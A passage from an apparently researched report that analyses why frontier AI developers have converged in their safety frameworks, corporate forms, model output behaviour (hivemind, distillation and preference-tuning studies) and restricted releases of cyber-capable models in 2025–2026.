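METR identified nine common elements. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run the model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and nine specify when testing will happen. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven include a commitment to test thoroughly enough to bring out a model's full abilities. Together, the frameworks contain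 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82%.

The frameworks are less alike in detail. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, sets its biological threshold at a model that could help someone with only introductory biology develop a weapon. A model can reach Microsoft's "high" level by helping someone with a general science education make a known weapon or by helping an expert make a new one. Cohere concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, which makes the thresholds hard to compare.

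*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looks more closely at the same twelve companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies and analyzes risks, what it does about them and who is responsible.

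| Developer | METR's common elements (of 9) | Score on the 65 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

Six frameworks contain all nine elements, yet their scores range from 18% to 34%. These findings are compatible because METR recorded whether a framework addressed a subject, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how specific and firm its commitments were against a deliberately demanding standard. Developers have converged much more on which subjects to address than on what to promise about each.

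The frameworks also leave out many of the same things. Nine of the twelve score zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and the other three score at most 10%. None reaches 25% on stating how much risk the developer will accept. Some of these gaps probably have a common cause, which is that nobody yet knows how to reliably estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. That doesn't excuse the gaps in governance. Seven of the twelve frameworks score zero on internal audit, although banks have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades.

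A framework that combined the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median score of 18%. Companies have evidently not adopted the strongest parts of their rivals' frameworks. For example, G42 has a formal management committee for AI risk, and no other company scores above 25% on that criterion.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and both weakened some commitments without explaining why. In February 2025, xAI's draft committed it to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some situations. In the August version, the company "may" do the second and makes no commitment to the first. Google DeepMind had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but the next version removed the figure. The new version also allows the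 company to justify a release by how little risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. If several companies reason this way, their standards can fall together.

Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may simplify its public document while tightening its internal practice. Both revisions also came out when SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, was close to becoming law. Company lawyers may have preferred "may" to "will" for that reason, though neither company has said so. By contrast, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, in 2026, it published its reasons at length.

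### Pledge, template or law

No law required any of the twelve companies to publish a framework at the time. The last of them did so about six months before California enacted SB 53. Some may have been preparing for laws they expected, since the EU's AI Act had passed in 2024 and California's legislature had debated SB 1047 the same year. But Magic, a small start-up, had little reason to prepare for a law like SB 53, which requires a framework only from developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

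The Seoul pledge fits the dates much better. Nine companies published after the summit, seven of them within a few weeks of the Paris deadline. The pledge is a mild form of coercive isomorphism, since governments asked for a public promise and set a date, but eight companies fell short without penalty. Every framework comes from a signatory, but this is weaker evidence of the pledge's influence than it looks, because companies that intended to write a framework had less reason to refuse to sign.

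*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says the text of the Seoul pledge probably came out of negotiation with AI firms in the weeks before the summit. Three companies already had frameworks by then, so governments were largely asking the others to do what those three had done.

There are also signs of direct copying. In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. A month later Naver, a South Korean internet company, published a framework that calls for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. The two companies are unlikely to have chosen both numbers independently. Uncertainty, which encourages mimetic isomorphism, was also present.

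Developers' discoveries of alarming abilities in their own models are an unlikely common cause of the frameworks. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1-preview model had reached "medium" biological risk, nine months after it published the framework that defined that level. Several companies that published frameworks in early 2025 also had models that were much less capable than the leading ones. A shared fear of future models could still be a common cause, but much of that fear spread through the same small group of researchers who recommended frameworks.

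METR belongs to that group, as does SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third in SaferAI's scoring, and Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection. METR also supplies templates. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU's code of practice and, to a lesser extent, on METR's own comparison of existing frameworks. A developer that followed it would be complying with a regulator, imitating its peers and taking professional advice at the same time.

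The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has published its own account of what a framework should contain. In 2025 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their frameworks contain an average of 8.8 of METR's nine elements, compared with 6.0 for the other six companies. Normative isomorphism predicts this difference, but the members are also larger and mostly closer to the frontier, so they had more reason and more staff to write a full framework. G42's framework contains all nine elements, although G42 is not a member.

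Movement of staff between companies only partly explains the similarity in safety frameworks. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the two companies have the highest-scoring frameworks. But Mistral, whose founders came from DeepMind and Meta, has not published a framework, and neither has Inflection, one of whose founders had co-founded DeepMind. A shared background may make people familiar with an idea without leading them to adopt it.

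### Laws that followed the firms

California's legislation started from what companies were already doing. The legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice," but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public (law reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that the most demanding proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Bills also lost provisions before they became law. New York's RAISE Act at first required outside evaluation of models and barred developers from releasing models that posed too much risk, but the final text contained neither provision. California's legislators added an outside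 evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before passage. CSIS attributes much of this to industry opposition.

The bills that passed added little to what the leading companies already said they did. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, added more, although its risk assessments also broadly matched procedures that developers claimed to follow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Critics had objected to the bill's new liability for harms, its required shutdown capability and its identity checks on customers of cloud computing, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025). SB 53 left these out and let companies fill in the requirements as they worked out best practice.

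The EU also shaped this history, but CSIS doubts that the EU simply exported its rules. The same few companies commented on every proposal, and some of the same experts worked on more than one. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then led work on part of the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and a report on AI policy that Newsom commissioned.

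States copied each other as well. Officials in New York used California's law as the starting point for theirs, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 then matched New York's computing and revenue thresholds to California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Lawmakers who aren't sure how to regulate a new technology have much the same reason to copy others as managers do.

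The Illinois law goes further by requiring an annual independent audit. G42's framework had already promised annual outside audits, and Anthropic's had promised roughly annual outside reviews of its procedures. OpenAI wrote in the Daily Herald that it had engaged with Illinois policymakers as the bill took shape, and it endorsed the result. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

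The laws have in turn changed what companies publish. Anthropic issued a separate compliance framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to show how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code, while keeping its older framework as the basis. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement would have applied to the sort of unexplained revision that Stelling and colleagues found. Each developer still writes the commitments that the law will require it to keep, much as American employers once decided what compliance with employment law meant.

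Governments may soon have more influence on firms. In November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that the state rather than companies should set baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations, which are not yet law, include independent testing throughout a model's development and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The shutdown power revives one of the most contested ideas in SB 1047.

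### Did any developer fail for want of a framework?

Of the twenty signatories, three (15%) had a framework at the time of the Seoul summit, and twelve (60%) had one at the end of 2025. The Price equation gives an upper limit on how much of such a rise closures could explain. If all eight companies without a proper framework had gone out of business, every survivor would have one, a rise of 85 percentage points. But only three of the twelve survivors had one at the start, so closures would account for 10 points of the rise and adoption for 75. In fact, most of the eight are still in business, so almost all of the actual 45-point rise comes from adoption.

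The best-known absorptions of AI developers don't suggest otherwise:

- **Google Brain** merged with DeepMind in April 2023, before anyone had a framework.
- **Inflection AI** lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, when only Anthropic and OpenAI had one.
- **Adept** lost its founders to Amazon in June 2024. Amazon had no framework at the time either.
- **Character.AI** lost its founders to Google in August 2024 and stopped trying to build the largest models.
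- **xAI** became part of SpaceX in February 2026, in a deal that valued it at about $250 billion. It did have a framework.

The buyers mostly wanted researchers, and the start-ups faced the enormous cost of training models. A full record of small companies that closed might look different, but few of them would have been large enough for anyone to expect a safety framework. Four of the nine leading developers in the Future of Life Institute's index compete without a framework.

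Competitive selection looks like a stronger explanation if companies are weighted by revenue, because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the first three adopters, have grown very quickly. But their customers seem to have come for the models, and there is no evidence that the frameworks attracted them. This could change if safety reports become a normal expectation in purchasing, fundraising and acquisitions, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* suggests they may. A start-up without one could then lose business.

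The evidence against selection is therefore strong. Judging by the dates, the Seoul pledge best explains when most companies adopted their frameworks, and the content suggests that they drew on a template METR and the first three developers had created. Legal coercion explains the later compliance documents but not the original spread. It is much harder to tell how far companies followed their peers' example and how far professional advice, because the same people often passed on both.

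### Corporate form has stayed varied

A framework is only a document. The developers differ much more in who owns them and who can overrule their managers. The Future of Life Institute recorded these arrangements, as of June 2026:

| Developer | Corporate form |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation; a trust with no financial stake gains the power to choose a majority of the board |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit foundation |
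| Google DeepMind | Part of Google |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of Alibaba |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | Ordinary for-profit companies |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation free of the nonprofit's control. Its leaders said it needed this change to raise money. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the conversion that October.

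Investors thus pushed OpenAI towards becoming an ordinary company, while critics and state officials pushed the other way. Both pressures were coercive, and together they produced a hybrid that no other leading developer has. OpenAI also appealed to imitation when Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff in May 2025 that public benefit corporations had become the standard structure for similar labs, naming Anthropic and xAI.

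xAI had in fact given up that status a year before. It became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and ended the arrangement in May 2024, without publicity. According to the Future of Life Institute, it went on describing itself in court as a benefit corporation as late as May 2025. OpenAI and xAI had therefore moved in opposite directions while facing the same competitors and many of the same investors.

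The theory of structural inertia predicts this contrast between documents and ownership, because changing who controls a company means persuading investors, directors and sometimes a state government. But inertia isn't the whole explanation, since a company with a dominant owner can alter its charter easily, as xAI's two quick changes show. Outside demands also differed. The Seoul pledge, the EU's code and the three state laws all call for a framework, but none calls for a developer to become a public benefit corporation.

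## Similarity among model behaviors

AI developers differ in who owns and controls them, but their models often give the same answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak".

A model can answer the same question differently each time because it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software running it picks at random according to those probabilities. Researchers can therefore measure both how much one model's answers vary and how closely different models resemble each other. If one model always answered "oak" and another always answered "pine", neither model's answers would vary, but the two models would not be alike.

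### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Two answers score close to 1 if their lists nearly match. Between different models, the average score ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. Their descriptions of a line of iPhone cases shared phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our".

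These scores mean little unless we know how answers to the same request would score if their ideas differed. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the scores of answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. Two metaphors about time could score higher than that just because they share a subject and a format, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, sought a fairer baseline by measuring the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median score was about 0.71, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. An average score of 0.71 between two models is therefore roughly what we would expect if their answers expressed different ideas.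 Some of the convergence effect remains, however, because pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from newer models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried. They concluded that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they didn't rule one out.

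Neither study had human answers to compare with. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) used 390 requests in 13 languages that several volunteers had already answered. The average similarity score was 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque. That exception may reflect the models' poor Basque more than originality, since their answers were generally less uniform in languages they translated badly.

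The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues showed that length did not explain why each model's own answers resembled one another, but they compared different models using only full-length answers and a single embedding model.

The one-word census compares models' answers by exact match rather than with embeddings. Parikh asked each model 96 questions, usually eight times each. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. For 20 categories, American psychologists had recorded the first example people gave when asked. In those categories, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers on average but only 36% of the people's. The people were undergraduates around 2004, so a broader group would probably have varied more. However, the undergraduates were more uniform than the models when naming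 a country, with 66% choosing the United States while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

Parikh's result is the clearest evidence that models behave alike, but it covers only one-word answers. Models that all name the same tree could still differ in how they handle a long conversation or a dangerous request.

### Shared mistakes

Two models that both know the capital of France will give the same answer, whatever their origins. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options.

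That baseline is too low because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Even two students who had never met would agree more than a third of the time when both were wrong. The answer key may also contain mistakes, and two models that both give the right answer to such a question are counted as sharing an error. This could partly explain why Kim and colleagues found more agreement between more accurate models.

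In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. Spiro puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

But Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and every forecaster faces the same outcomes. If one forecaster always says 50% and another always says 40%, both will be too high whenever the answer is no and too low whenever it is yes. Their errors will correlate perfectly, even though neither forecaster uses any information about the questions. The 0.77 correlation therefore reflects both shared misjudgment and the difficulty of the questions.

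The studies also tested different generations of models:

| Study | Models tested include | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (2024) | Random choice among wrong answers |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Typical human forecasters |
| Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max (to early 2025) | Answers to unrelated requests |
| Davey and colleagues | Qwen3, Gemma 3 (2025) | About three people per request |
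| Schaeffer and colleagues | 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI | Different ideas for the same request |
| Parikh | GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 (2026) | First answers of US undergraduates |

After separating small models from large ones, Parikh found no overall trend towards models becoming more alike across generations. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers than older ones, but several of the newest Claude models gave less conventional answers.

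### Shared training data

Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example answers. Preference tuning trains it on judgments about which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning rewards it for results such as correct solutions. Few developers publish a version from each stage, so most of the evidence on when models become alike comes from two open families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which the same laboratory produced.

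If models learn the same favorite answers from the same web pages, their similarity has a common cause. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* by fine-tuning a base model from Meta on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors that showed the format but did not mention time or rivers. The model's most common metaphor for time was still a river, which it can't have learned from the fine-tuning examples.

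Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor for each of five subjects. When the model already favored the metaphor, its share of the answers rose to between 48% and 92%. When the metaphor was odd, such as "time is a sandwich", the model never picked it up from a single example; it took five to seven copies. They concluded that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens favorites from pretraining but seldom creates them.

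The census supports the same conclusion. For each category, Parikh compared the probabilities that several base models assigned to about six of the panel's popular answers. The most popular answer already had the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

Word frequency alone does not explain the favorites. If models chose among the answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text, the most popular answer would have an average share of 12%, not the actual 63%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it accounted for only 4 of 828 answers when Parikh asked for a vegetable. Something in the text makes a carrot a better example of a vegetable, but nobody has identified what.

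The forecasting study weakly suggests that models learn human habits of judgment. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters tended to err on the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. But Spiro calculated this from only five topic categories, and the match disappeared in later questions.

There is even less evidence about architecture, the basic design of a model's network. Nearly all current models are transformers, and that alone could give them common tendencies. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same specific architecture agreed on errors about 8 percentage points more often, but such models often descend from the same base model too. None of these studies trained different architectures on identical data, which would be a good test.

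### Training on another model's answers

A developer can also train its model (the student) on answers from someone else's model (the teacher). This method, called distillation, is the closest thing to imitation among models.

Two competent models may act alike simply because a task has only one solution, so it is hard to tell from the finished models why they are similar. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by examining optional actions. It studies models working as customer-service agents with access to tools, such as a program that looks up a booking. To cancel a flight, every successful agent has to call the cancellation tool, but only some check the booking first. The study scored how similarly models made such choices, ordered their actions and reused the results.

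Yang and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 performing tasks. As a control, they used DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the fine-tuning.

| Similarity of the student to | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (teacher) | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek R1 (control) | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The student moved closer to its teacher and further from the control, which is good evidence that distillation passes on particular habits. If the student had only become better at the job, it should have moved closer to both. A cruder measure, which compared entire sequences of actions without singling out these habits, rose by about 0.2 for both models and so did not show the difference.

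Among 18 commercial and open models, Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the non-Anthropic model closest to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It scored 82.7%, almost the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, at 83.0%. In one task, both Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first tried an unnecessary search by email address, which GPT-5 skipped. The pattern is consistent with distillation, but Moonshot could also have arrived at similar behavior through similar data or methods.

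Other developers disclose their use of outside models. OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples include answers from DeepSeek R1, a Qwen model and three versions of GPT. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families and recorded 2,778 links to datasets, benchmarks and other models, some of which ran through as many as nine steps. The true number of links is probably higher, because developers don't disclose everything.

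Copying can also happen by accident. According to Hong and colleagues, Anthropic inadvertently trained an early version of Claude 4 on false statements that Claude 3 had produced, and the new model repeated them. The same could happen between companies when one developer trains on web data that contains output from another's model. Shared web data and copying would then no longer be separate explanations for why models are alike.

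### Which stage removes the variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety different versions of OLMo 3 lost on 15 kinds of task. The figures are percentages of the base model's variety:

| Version | Change in fine-tuning | Change in preference tuning | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
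| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | | 93% |

The reasoning version learned from the answers of two teacher models, while the chat version used broader data. Narrow example data therefore seems to reduce variety sooner, although the comparison isn't clean because the chat version started from the fine-tuned reasoning version. Going straight from the base model to reinforcement learning preserved nearly all the variety, so training after pretraining doesn't have to cause the loss.

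Parikh's census connects these results, which concern the variety of a single model's answers, to similarity between models. In the larger OLMo model, the share of answers that matched the most common answer across all 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after fine-tuning, then barely changed, ending at 57%. As the model's answers became less varied, they also became more like other models' answers.

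Fine-tuning might make models alike by bringing out favorites the base model already had, as Fortier and colleagues argue, or by passing on a teacher model's favorites. The word "serendipity" suggests that it can pass on a teacher's. Among the 105 models, it made up 46% of the answers to "Pick a word". The larger OLMo base model never gave it in 199 tries, but after fine-tuning it made up 14% of the answers. The word appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of those examples showed an invented tool that returns random words, and it returned "serendipity" most often. Later training stages reduced the word's share to 2%, so this source can't explain why finished commercial models still favor it.

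### Preference tuning as selection

A common form of preference tuning shows the model pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more likely. This fits the conditions for selection below the level of the firm fairly well. Answers compete for a limited amount of probability, since making one more likely makes the others less likely. The model's parameters retain the result.

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) compares the brands that models name with the brands they pick. Models tend to answer Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend some brands and then pick one. Across 102 models, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of 42 categories, and models from different developers largely agreed on the new choice.

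In three open models, preference tuning increased the probability of the recommended brand, relative to the commonly named one, by 11 to 24 percentage points. Fine-tuning had no consistent effect. The preference data hardly mentioned brands, and in OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs of answers, the better answer named the recommended brand only three times. The model seems to have learned what good answers are like in general and applied this to shoe recommendations.

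Tülu's base model learned different associations during pretraining. It often completed a sentence recommending a web browser with "Firefox", but completed one about a well-known browser with "Chrome". Preference tuning strengthened the kind of association seen in the recommendation. This resembles selection among organizations, which also requires existing variety.

Developers often use other models to judge which answer is better. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tülu 3, and preference tuning moved Tülu's picks about 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. If several developers use the same judge, selection will push their models in the same direction, and the developers will in effect copy the judge's standards. However, the evidence comes from one laboratory's models, and the brands that the smaller OLMo model actually named changed mainly during reinforcement learning.

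### Users who pull models apart

The effect of human feedback depends on who gives it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how it could make models less alike. If Democrats and Republicans choose different models, and each developer trains on its own users' feedback, the models will diverge politically, which gives users another reason to choose the model that suits them.

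In an experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. In a later experiment that drew on this result, two copies of the same model received feedback from simulated users based on opinion surveys. The users were 90% Democrats for one copy and 90% Republicans for the other. Both copies were then asked 160 new questions on which the parties differ strongly.

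Copies of a Mistral model gave different answers to 12% of the questions, compared with 21% for an OpenAI open model and 41% for a small Qwen model. In all five runs with each model, the average difference was in the expected political direction. The main experiment had no pairs of copies trained on the same mix of users, so random variation in training may account for some of the disagreement. But in a smaller test, disagreement fell from 32% with separate feedback to 4% when both copies learned from everyone's feedback.

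Törnberg and colleagues also simulated 5,000 users choosing among four models. In each round, users favored models close to their own politics, and each model moved towards its users' views while a second force pulled it back to a common starting point. Small differences grew when users cared enough about politics and models responded strongly enough to feedback. When the simulation shuffled feedback among the models, the differences almost disappeared, even though users went on choosing as before.

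This is the same idea as shops surviving in separate niches. It may not describe the actual market, because the simulated audiences were far more divided than the people in the earlier experiment, where the gap between the parties' choices was 10 to 20 percentage points. With weaker training, the two copies disagreed on only 3% to 4% of questions. A model could also give Democrats and Republicans different answers, which would reduce the need for separate models. The study shows that selection by users doesn't have to make models alike, but not that commercial models are becoming less alike.

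### Benchmarks, laws and professional habits

Developers also face common outside demands. They publish scores on the same benchmarks, and customers use those scores to compare models. Hong and colleagues count benchmarks among the influences on a model because developers design towards them. Designing towards the same benchmarks could explain why more accurate models make more similar errors, but another possible explanation is that larger models learn more from the same data. Researchers would have to train similar models towards different benchmarks to isolate the effect of the benchmarks.

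Legal duties could make models refuse the same requests or give the same warnings. The American laws on safety frameworks mostly govern documents and procedures, so they are unlikely to explain why models choose the same metaphor. Comparing one developer's models in countries with different rules would be a fair test of legal pressure, but none of the studies here included such a comparison.

The sequence of training stages is the best evidence of a professional norm. Many developers fine-tune a model, then tune it on preferences, then use reinforcement learning, and researchers publish and teach these methods. Hong and colleagues found that developers often justified their choice of datasets and models as established practice, though they also cited performance and efficiency.

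The usual training sequence also has good practical reasons behind it. An AI judge preferred stories from the finished OLMo 3 chat and reasoning models to those from the base model more than 97% of the time, even though the finished models' stories were much less varied. The version trained only with reinforcement learning kept its variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

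The usual methods do not determine how conventional a model will be. Of two DeepSeek models built on the same base model, one gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the census's 96 categories, while the other did so in only seven. The difference came from training after the base model, so a developer's choices at that stage matter a great deal. There is no direct evidence of how much staff who move between developers influence the way models answer.

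### Where theories of organizations fit badly

A model's developer may seek legitimacy to reassure customers or protect a license, and may copy a rival because it is unsure what works, but the model itself does neither. Calling a model's behavior "mimetic" is therefore a claim about the developer's decision, and checking it requires knowing why the developer made that decision. A developer may distill a rival's model to save money, for example, rather than because it is uncertain.

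The developer chooses what to copy, but with less control than an organization usually has. A company can adopt a rival's divisional structure without its dress code, but a developer that trains on another model's answers to gain its skill with bookings may also get its unnecessary email searches. In this respect, distillation is more like inheritance than imitation, although a model can inherit traits from many others, including competitors' products.

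Shared causes matter more for similarity among models than among organizations. Two models may have learned nearly everything from overlapping collections of text, whereas two hospitals whose staff may have learned from the same textbooks still have different employees, patients and histories.

### How much remains unexplained

Kim and colleagues tried to predict which pairs of models would share errors, using features such as the developer, accuracy and, where known, the architecture and size. In three datasets, these features accounted for between 34% and 62% of the variation. On one leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the companies had disclosed no connection between the models.

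The regressions also explain only why some pairs of models agree more than others, not why agreement is high in general. Having the same developer added just 2 to 7 percentage points, so most of the agreement was also present between models from different companies. That agreement could come from common data, copying or tempting wrong answers.

The most likely explanation for the similarity among the open models is that pretraining makes similar answers the most probable in each model, fine-tuning concentrates responses on those answers, and preference tuning changes some of them. Nobody has measured how much each stage contributes to the similarity among commercial models, because their developers don't release the intermediate versions or fully disclose the training data.

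## Similarity among deployment practices

A developer decides who may use its model, what product to build around it and how to test it, though it can't fully control how the model will answer. By late 2026 the leading American developers had made similar choices on all three, and the dates of those choices help show why.

### Restricted access to models that can hack

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. Attackers could use the same ability, so Anthropic did not release the model to the public and instead gave it to about 50 organizations that could use it to repair their own systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase among the first partners.

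OpenAI began a pilot program for vetted security teams in February, according to Claw Times, and in April gave approved users special versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Google followed on 21 July with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) describes as open only to governments and selected partners. By September, Google's formal program, Fairwind, had more than 650 participants.

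The three best-known restricted releases of 2026 differ in what they withheld and for how long:

| Model | First release | Wider release | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 7 April, to about 50 organizations | 9 June, as Fable 5, a version with stricter safeguards | Mythos itself |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, to organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak program | Planned for paying users within days | The most advanced cyber abilities |
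| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, to Fairwind partners | Mid-October, to developers and paying subscribers | Google's separate cyber models |

Argon's restricted phase lasted only two weeks, during which Google kept testing the model, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. This phase was closer to a staged launch than to Anthropic's refusal to release Mythos.

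The companies gave similar reasons for restricting access. Anthropic explained in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that skills that help security teams fix flaws also help criminals exploit them. Google's Four Flynn wrote in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) that early access gives defenders an "adaptation window" before attackers get similar tools. OpenAI appealed to its own safety framework, saying in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the "Critical" threshold because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

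The companies also had a commercial motive. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) noted that selective access let both companies sell capabilities they considered too dangerous for general release. But they don't seem to have restricted access to keep prices high. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) for Mythos Preview, but only $8 for its November successor, Mythos 5.2, which it offered to far more customers.

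A common cause explains the timing fairly well. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to the model's general ability to understand and modify complex software. Any developer that makes its models good enough at programming will therefore face the same problem, whether or not it watches its rivals. OpenAI's pilot also began before Anthropic announced Mythos, so OpenAI can't have copied the idea from Project Glasswing.

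All three companies responded to the shared problem by setting up programs that vet organizations and give them access to stronger cyber tools than the public gets. They could have postponed their models or released only versions that refuse dangerous requests, so copying is a plausible explanation for this similarity. It is especially plausible for Google, which could observe Anthropic's program from the inside as a launch partner.

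The programs also share customers. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks joined Project Glasswing at its launch and were early users of GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Customers who deal with several developers may ask each for similar terms. There is no direct evidence of either route, so imitation remains a reasonable guess about how these programs were designed.

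### When the US government restricted the models

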